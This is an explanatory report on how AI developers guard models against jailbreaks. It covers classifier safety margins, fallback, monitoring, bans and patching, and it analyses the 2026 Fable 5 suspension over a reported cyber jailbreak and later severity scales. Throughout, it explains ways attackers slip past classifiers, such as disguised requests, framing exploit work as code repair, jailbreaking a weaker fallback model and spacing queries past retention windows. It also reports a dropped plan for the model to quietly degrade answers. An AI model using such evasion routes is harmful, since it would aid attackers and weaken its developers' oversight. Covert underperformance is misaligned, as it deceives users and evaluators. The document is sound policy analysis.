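No classifier can separate the four categories perfectly, so Anthropic adds a safety margin. In a simple version, the classifier scores each request by how harmful it looks and blocks everything above a threshold, and lowering that threshold widens the margin.

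In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a high threshold, it might catch 90 of the harmful requests and block 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. With a lower threshold, which gives a wider margin, it might catch 99 and block 5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. Because harmful requests are so rare, the wider margin catches only nine more of them while blocking about 40,000 more harmless requests.

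A wider margin can also make a jailbreak less broad. In the next table, harmful requests have scores spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, and a disguise lowers every score by the same amount.

| How much the disguise lowers each score | Harmful requests unlocked at a threshold of 0.5 | Harmful requests unlocked at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | None |
| 0.4 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |

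With the lower threshold, the weakest disguise unlocks only requests in the safety margin, so Anthropic would call it a minor jailbreak. The strongest disguise still unlocks most of the harmful requests. A real disguise would not lower every score equally. One that made every request look completely harmless would work at either threshold. The margin therefore helps most against weak disguises, which tend to be narrow, and least against the strongest universal jailbreaks.

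Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any previous launch and expected the false alarms to frustrate users. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but they affected some subjects much more. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered them, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

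Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It preferred this to delaying the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests triggered the safeguards. The safeguards still blocked dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research.

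Retraining a classifier can be better than moving its threshold, because a more accurate classifier can raise fewer false alarms without missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. But its announcement has no figure for resistance to jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement for users made attacks easier.

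### Fallback to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user. At launch the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, and by August Anthropic was using Opus 5 for biology. Someone whose harmless question is blocked can still get an answer, which makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate.

Fallback does not help against a jailbreak that the classifiers miss, whether universal or narrow. If the classifiers catch the attempt, the attacker can try to jailbreak the substitute, Opus 4.8, which was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in the tests by Franco and 0DIN. Anthropic accepts this because the weaker model cannot give a malicious user as much help.

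Notifying the user also has a drawback, because it shows an attacker which attempts have failed. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers, without saying so, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that critics feared this would prevent academics from measuring the model properly and make Anthropic's releases hard to trust. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy the day after launch and switched to a visible fallback.

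### Retention and monitoring

Monitoring can catch a jailbreak after it gets past the real-time classifiers. Anthropic notes that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't have to finish before the user sees an answer. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described a small model that would scan conversations using little compute and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model.

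Monitoring works best against universal jailbreaks because people use them repeatedly. The same method may appear in dozens of one person's requests, or in many people's requests after someone publishes it. When Anthropic learns of a new method, it can search stored conversations for the same pattern. A narrow jailbreak may appear in only one conversation, which may look like normal security work.

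To make this possible, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days. The policy also covers Mythos 5 and any future model that is at least as capable, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The analyst firm Forrester explains in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrides earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept no data. Anthropic does not train models on the stored data, logs any access by its staff, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

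Customers with confidential material therefore have to accept less privacy or use another model. Anthropic acknowledges that the policy has "real costs for us with customers". Most of the users who lose privacy are harmless, because Anthropic has to store everyone's conversations to find the few harmful ones.

Thirty days may also be too short to catch a patient attacker. Anthropic expects a weapons project to take weeks or months and to involve dozens of queries. If someone sent 40 queries evenly over 120 days, Anthropic would have only about ten of them in storage at any time. It could still notice a query on arrival, but it would have less evidence of a pattern.

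### Account bans

A developer can also suspend or ban people who keep making suspicious requests. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer checks users' identities so that a banned person can't easily open another account. The developer also reports the worst cases to the authorities.

Account bans are most effective against attackers who need many narrow jailbreaks. Each new search involves failed attempts that the developer may notice, so a project that needs a separate jailbreak for each of 20 steps could put the attacker's account at risk 20 times. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak takes most of that risk during the search, and one who uses a published universal jailbreak may avoid almost all of the risk. Bans do little against an attacker who needs only one narrow jailbreak and finds it quickly.

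Clymer and colleagues recommend testing bans separately from jailbreaks, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. For example, if a tester spends 30 hours on jailbreaks and would have been banned four times, with a five-hour penalty for each ban, the total is 50 hours.

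### Patching

Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can train its classifiers to block it. Anthropic asks language models to write many variations of the reported attack and adds them to the training data. To test this approach, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. After it trained classifiers on variations of the earlier half, the success rate of the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent.

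A new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, but can take days to deploy. If an attack reveals a more fundamental weakness, fixing it may take weeks or months. Patches can also increase false alarms. In the same test, the share of harmless questions blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

Patching is more effective against universal jailbreaks because one patch can block a method for every question and every user. A patch for a narrow jailbreak may close only one gap. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added after the June dispute blocked the reported narrow technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding.

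Developers also have to find out about a jailbreak before they can patch it. Anthropic hires companies to watch public forums and black markets. It also runs a bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks, which paid between $1,500 and $26,000 in 2025, with more for broader and more accurate jailbreaks. A tester who earned the maximum for 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour, so skilled testers have a good reason to report universal jailbreaks but less reason to report narrow ones.

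### Arguing that the residual risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk of misuse that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic's main rules on it are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. The version in force in May 2025 required safeguards to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" dangerous capabilities. Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously harmful information, and Anthropic had to be able to find and fix jailbreaks promptly.

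Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, rather than to block every path. It expected non-experts to need prolonged help with a biological or chemical weapon, so it considered a publicly known universal jailbreak that gave accurate and detailed answers the biggest danger. Anthropic expected such a jailbreak to be available for no more than one day in every five to ten, because it would be hard to find and quick to fix.

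That is between 10 and 20 per cent of the time, or about seven to fifteen jailbreaks a year if each lasted five days. The figure is an expectation rather than a measurement, and an attacker could still ask dozens of questions in a single day and save the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan this way and carry it out later without the model, but thinks this is less likely to succeed because a novice would benefit far more from continuing advice.

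Anthropic also considered attackers who find a universal jailbreak themselves or buy one privately. It called both unlikely, because the attacker would need the jailbreak well before bounty participants and other researchers found it. Later testing casts some doubt on this. When outside experts tested the two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, they found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants had missed. An attacker who found one would not report it to Anthropic, as those experts did.

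The argument also relied partly on jailbreaks making answers worse. In the public demonstration, answers from successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than the unguarded model's answers on seven of the eight questions. But Anthropic pointed out that participants could move on as soon as an answer passed, so they had little reason to improve it. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic have since found that some jailbreaks barely reduce the accuracy of newer models, which weakens this part of the argument.

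Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help. This matters more for cyberattacks, where one exploit may be enough. For Fable 5, Anthropic therefore argued instead that the safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. A narrow jailbreak adds little risk if it only unlocks what other models already do.

The two arguments use different baselines. The 2025 report measured harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, while the argument for Fable 5 compares that model with other current models. The second baseline rises whenever a company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, so each new model could add little risk by comparison even as the total risk grows.

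In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports, which are meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Less than a year earlier, the company had said that nobody could confidently quantify the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also have frameworks for severe risks, and most require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. The first cyber threshold that *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) lists for Google DeepMind is met when a model helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Such thresholds determine when safeguards are necessary, but not how broad a jailbreak those safeguards may let through.

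The Frontier Model Forum also notes that these thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. That focus fits the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, but the experts it leaves out may need only a narrow jailbreak and could cause greater harm.

OpenAI does not seem to treat a universal jailbreak as enough reason to withhold a model. It released GPT-5.6 after fixing the attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had reportedly found, although the institute expected similar ones to turn up. Like Anthropic, OpenAI seems to accept that universal jailbreaks will exist and to rely on making them harder to find and use.

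### From red-team hours to expected harm

Anthropic's 2025 argument is mostly qualitative, whereas Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could turn red-teaming results into an estimate of harm. They define a universal jailbreak strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way to reword any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. A method that needs hours of work for each question would not qualify.

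They calculate the expected harm per year, *R*, as:

> *R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long different attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer finds the harm that the model adds by calculating *R* with the safeguarded model and subtracting *R* without any model.

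In a simplified example, there are 50 attempts a year. Attackers who persist long enough to finish have a 10 per cent chance of success, and those who give up earlier have none.

| Situation | Hours needed to finish | Attackers who persist that long | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 400 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Model without safeguards | 200 | 60% | 3 |
| Model with safeguards | 300 | 20% | 1 |
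| Safeguards defeated by a public universal jailbreak | 205 | Just under 60% | About 3 |

The unguarded model adds 2.5 successful attacks a year, and the safeguards reduce this to 0.5. They work only by taking up attackers' time, so a published universal jailbreak that takes five hours to use removes almost all the benefit. The numbers in the table are invented, and a real developer would have to estimate them from red-teaming, tests of the model's capabilities and experts' judgements.

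The developer in the safety case compares the estimate with a limit it chose in advance and releases the model only if the estimate is below it. It continues red-teaming after release, and testers may buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker could. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues consider a month short enough in their example because the developer gets three months' warning in their simulation.

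Testing also has to account for patches. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next daily update, whereas a real attacker in the model can use only a few answers a day. In the example, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Assuming that attackers can use only a few answers a day would make the safeguards look stronger than they are if attackers could save answers for later, a possibility that also creates uncertainty in Anthropic's argument.

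### When the weights are public

The safety case assumes that the safeguards stay in place, so it fails if an attacker obtains the model's weights. Anthropic considered this in 2025 and concluded that the vast majority of attackers would find its weights very hard to steal. But its security standard for the model did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working under a state's control, because Anthropic had amended its policy that same month to exclude them.

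For models whose weights are already public, Clymer and colleagues point instead to the argument that society can become resilient enough to limit the harm from misuse. For example, defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them.

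## The Fable 5 suspension and the dispute over which jailbreaks justify action

Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and released the model anyway. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it over a jailbreak, and Anthropic had to shut the model down for everyone. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other models could already do what it unlocked. Officials said the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. There was no agreed rule for deciding which jailbreaks justify withdrawing a model, and the two sides' statements imply different rules.

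### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

On Thursday, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 should have withheld, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued the case in a series of tense calls with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary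 Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Willison (2026) records in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* that his access ended at 9:59 that evening.

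Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it needs an export licence. He cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions whether these powers cover this use. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and people use Fable 5 remotely. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

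Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. Commerce led the talks, and the National Security Agency and the White House science office also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations.

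Mythos 5 came back first although it has fewer safeguards, so Lutnick must have considered both how well it resisted jailbreaks and who would use it. The original directive also depended on the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check that, an American who knew the jailbreak could have kept using Fable 5.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Neither Amazon nor the government has published the researchers' report, so outsiders know its contents only through people who have read it. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

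Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, gives more detail in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She writes that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus for a security review of open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and of new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

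Anthropic's "exploit demonstration" may be one of Moussouris's test scripts. A script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. The same script shows how to exploit the flaw when it is run on an unrepaired copy of the program.

Accounts also differ on how new the flaws were. Anthropic described them on 12 June as minor and previously known. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, describes a method that gave access to capabilities such as finding previously unknown ("zero-day") vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. The planted flaws that Moussouris mentions fall between the two, because a model that finds one is not just recalling a published flaw but may still be unable to find flaws that experts have missed in real software.

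The published accounts omit most of what a tester would need to judge the jailbreak's severity, including how many programs the researchers tried, how often the technique worked, how much skill the manual steps took, and whether the technique unlocked other blocked tasks. It is also unclear how many outsiders have read the report. Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had, but in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar referred to "a lot of" cybersecurity experts who had seen it.

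### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic first addressed how broad the jailbreak was. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. This got one kind of request past the classifiers that normally block it, and Anthropic considered that request a borderline case within the safety margin.

Whether that is narrow depends on what counts as a separate task, since anyone could make the same request about a different program. If a test has 50 blocked tasks and the technique unlocks only two, finding a flaw and demonstrating it, its breadth is 4 per cent. If 40 of the 50 tasks instead ask for flaws in 40 different programs, and the technique works on those 40, its breadth is 80 per cent. Anthropic has published no such measurement, so "narrow" is its judgement of the kind of behaviour involved.

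Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

| What Fable 5 did in the report | Other models that could do it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, including the three above, GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

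Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese open-source model, so US export controls cannot withdraw it. Anthropic also said that publicly available models could find the flaws without a jailbreak. If so, an attacker looking for these flaws had no reason to use Fable 5.

The tests are good evidence about the flaws in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a weak model and a strong one can both find an easy flaw. It matters more whether the same request, made about harder code, would have got Fable 5 to find something the other models could not. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its account gives no results for harder code.

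Anthropic then pointed out that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, even though several groups, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had tested it extensively before launch. This supports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards were strong overall, but it is weak evidence of how much damage the Amazon technique could do.

Finally, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because it said every safeguard in use is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. AISI's results support this, since it had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious, in every system covered by its trends report. The argument is strong against a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal. It is weaker against a rule that covers only models whose safeguards restrict unusually dangerous capabilities,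 because most releases could continue under that rule.

Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and said the directive had not followed such a process.

### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the administration's version the next day, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or take the model down. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Sacks thought it inconsistent for a company with Anthropic's reputation for safety to dismiss a jailbreak as not serious. He accused it of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according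 to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

Officials also rejected Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same. Fortune (2026) reports that they still believed the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. This argument concerns how easily a more hostile group could extract something worse, rather than what the researchers had extracted.

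Lutnick gave a different kind of reason in his letter. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The risk of such use could in principle justify controls on a model that nobody had jailbroken, especially one with few safeguards such as Mythos 5, so the letter sets no threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action.

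Concerns about China predated the jailbreak. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. Financial Express relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's method, but the basis for this suspicion is unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations, and that it blocks access from inside China.

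The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), senior officials call the controls a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company got 90 minutes to remove the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat. The 90 minutes could have been an ultimatum after longer talks, but that wouldn't explain the claim of no earlier notice. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release.

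Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export controls bureau, defended the directive before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He also confirmed that the directive had not gone through an interagency review, and said it had not needed one.

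Four House members from both parties had already asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind the decision. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), dated 18 June, they also asked whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. The answers would show whether the government had considered uplift, meaning what the jailbroken model gave an attacker beyond existing tools.

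### What Amazon has said

Amazon has said little in public about what its researchers found. A spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask the company, as a large cloud provider, for advice on security risks, and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. This fits a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but does not establish whether the researchers were testing at the government's request or on their own initiative. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House.

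Amazon's business interests make its motives unclear. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed and up to $20 billion more pledged. Amazon also supplies computing power to Anthropic and competes with it in AI. A shutdown would hurt Amazon's investment but might help its competing products. Amazon, which had raised the alarm, later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

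### Moussouris, other security experts and CAISI

Moussouris disputed that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards at all. In her view, Fable 5 responded to defensive requests as it should, because defenders need a model that can fix flaws and write tests to confirm the fixes. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She added that open-weight and foreign models, beyond the reach of US controls, would match most of Fable 5's capabilities within months.

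Her reading is the most detailed public account. Willison quotes The Atlantic's report that Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. But a request can be unsafe even if defenders make it every day. An attacker could ask Fable 5 to fix someone else's open-source program and learn where the program's flaws are. Her argument is strongest when combined with Anthropic's tests, because an attacker gains little from an answer that Kimi K2.7 would also give.

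Other experts made a similar argument in an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. Reuters reported that more than 80 people had signed by 15 June, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They also said that secure code review should not count as an offensive capability. CyberScoop notes that the directive did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar tools for finding and repairing flaws.

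The signatories know what other models can do from their own work, but Moussouris says the colleagues who shared her concerns had not yet read Amazon's report. Their letter is therefore better evidence of what AI hacking tools can generally do than of what this particular jailbreak can do. It is also in tension with Anthropic's 30 June claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". If Anthropic is right, a jailbreak that reached the underlying model's full abilities would be more dangerous than the signatories suggest.

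CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Even if this is accurate, it doesn't mean CAISI opposed the directive, since the researchers could have considered the safeguards the best available but still too weak for a model with these capabilities. Kessler's testimony also doesn't establish what advice, if any, CAISI gave before 12 June.

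### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

If 1 per cent of attempts got through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The 99 per cent figure is therefore reassuring only if Anthropic is right that the leaked answers are of little use, or if its monitoring detects the repeated attempts. The figure also applies only to the technique in the report, so a different way of disguising the same request might succeed more often.

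Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic did block the technique with a new classifier, but the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more in its announcement. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way and leave bugs unfixed.

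It is unclear how much the classifier influenced the government's decision to lift the controls. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick referred in his letter of 26 June to "significant progress" and to a commitment to work on protocols and standards, which he did not explain. An earlier Axios report, quoted by Willison, suggests that personal relations mattered too. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the answer might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

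### Four standards for action

The positions in the dispute suggest four standards for when a jailbreak justifies restricting a model. The next table applies them to Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

| Jailbreaks that justify action | Fable 5 in June 2026 | GPT-5.5 when AISI jailbroke it |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Restrict | Restrict |
| Any that unlock harmful behaviour | Depends on whether the exploit demonstration counts as harmful | Restrict |
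| Only universal ones | Leave available | Restrict |
| Only those that add real uplift | Leave available, if Anthropic's tests are representative | Depends on what other tools could already do |

Anthropic believes the directive in effect applied the first standard, under which any jailbreak is enough to justify action. Axios reported that one way out of the dispute was to make Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak, but acknowledged that this might not be achievable. The standard is simple because nobody has to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and even a minor one shows that the developer's tests missed something. But if no model can meet it, regulators must either ban every model or choose which failures to punish. Limiting the standard to models with the most dangerous underlying capabilities would reduce this problem. Regulators would then have to measure those capabilities consistently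 across companies, and the House members asked whether Commerce had done so.

The government's public statements come closest to the second standard, since officials said the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also gave some weight to harm when it stressed that nobody had shown it a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. However, it is hard to decide what counts as harmful. In July, Anthropic listed writing exploits among the high-risk uses that its classifiers should block, and Amazon's researchers had obtained one exploit demonstration. On a strict reading, that demonstration would be enough to justify action, but the same code could be an ordinary test of a repair, and a ban based on the text alone would not account for the user's intent.

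No party has proposed that only universal jailbreaks should count, although Anthropic's emphasis on the lack of one suggests such a standard. Under it, Fable 5 would have stayed available while regulators acted against models that were easier to jailbreak. Regulators would have restricted GPT-5.5 at least until OpenAI blocked the attack, though AISI could not verify how well the final fix worked. The main objection is that a narrow jailbreak could do great damage by giving an attacker the one exploit they lacked, and regulators would have no grounds to act on it. They would also have to choose among the conflicting definitions of "universal".

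The open letter favours the uplift standard, and Anthropic implicitly applied it when it tested other models. Under that standard, Fable 5 would probably have stayed available, because even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The standard is also practical, because withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But uplift is hard to measure from a few examples, and those in Amazon's report may have been too easy to show what Fable 5 could add. The standard also becomes more permissive whenever another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards.

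Regulators could combine these standards, for example by acting on any jailbreak that gives real uplift and urgently testing any universal one, even before anyone has measured its uplift. By 18 June, the White House and Anthropic had begun working on a way to grade the severity of a model's security flaws and use the result to guide government intervention, according to Politico, as relayed in Newsquawk's *The White House and Anthropic are working on a framework*.

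### Who should grade the failure

A developer that grades its own jailbreaks has a conflict of interest, because a low grade keeps the product on sale. Anthropic had more than usual at stake in June because it had confidentially filed to go public. It judged the jailbreak minor, chose the models for comparison, and selected at least one of the experts who saw the report. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, and the account of 30 June added the exploit demonstration.

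None of this shows that Anthropic's conclusions were wrong. Moussouris and the open letter support parts of its case, and other laboratories could repeat its tests if they had the report. Anthropic also has the best access to the evidence because it can run Fable 5 with and without safeguards and search its logs for other uses of the technique. It would be sensible for the developer to collect the evidence and for someone else to assign the grade.

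The government's neutrality was also open to question. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that the June directive was related to this dispute. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. CAISI has the technical skill to grade jailbreaks, but it is part of the department that issued the directive.

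The administration has since introduced a classified review of advanced models' cyber capabilities. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that publishing the benchmark could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems, but that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government treats companies consistently. An independent laboratory with access to the classified tests could publish its grades and the reasons for them without revealing the tests.

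### The case for precaution

Officials had to decide before anyone could establish how dangerous the jailbreak was. They can lift a suspension within weeks, but they can't take back an exploit once attackers have it. Suspending a model can therefore make sense even when the jailbreak is probably harmless.

Precaution can justify a short suspension without justifying a long one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suspension does society 1 unit of harm a day and a dangerous jailbreak would do 20. Suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is dangerous is above 5 per cent. If officials put that chance at 20 per cent on Friday, the suspension prevents an expected 4 units of harm a day and causes 1. If tests over the weekend cut the chance to 2 per cent, the suspension prevents only 0.4 units a day, and officials should lift it on Monday. Fable 5 was unavailable for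 more than two weeks, although Anthropic says it found on the first day that other models could discover the same flaws.

The officials may have had reasons to doubt Anthropic's finding. The company had an interest in the result, and a weekend is not long enough to try the technique on many kinds of difficult code. Evidence that a hostile group was using the jailbreak would have made a longer suspension easier to defend, but the officials have not released any.

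The suspension also had a downside for security, because it took a defensive tool away from people who protect computer systems. This was clearest for Mythos 5, whose users lost access for two weeks. They already had permission to use capabilities that Fable 5's safeguards block, so a way around those safeguards did little to change the risk from these users.

A more limited response might have kept much of the benefit of caution with less disruption. Anthropic could have sent all requests to find or fix security flaws to Opus 4.8 while it and the government tested the technique on harder code. This would have inconvenienced programmers, but other users could have kept Fable 5, and the trusted partners could have kept Mythos 5.

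## How severity scales weigh breadth against other factors

In July 2026, as Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, so that developers and governments could describe severity in the same terms. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with a framework built on similar factors. Both scales consider breadth but give more weight to capability gain, or uplift. A universal jailbreak can therefore get the lowest rating, while a narrow one that provides a dangerous new capability can get a high rating.

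### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic drafted the scale with its partners in Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, so one of the companies helping to write the scale also employs the researchers who reported the June jailbreak.

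A rating starts with scores on four axes.

| Axis | What the scorer asks | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nothing the attacker lacked | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
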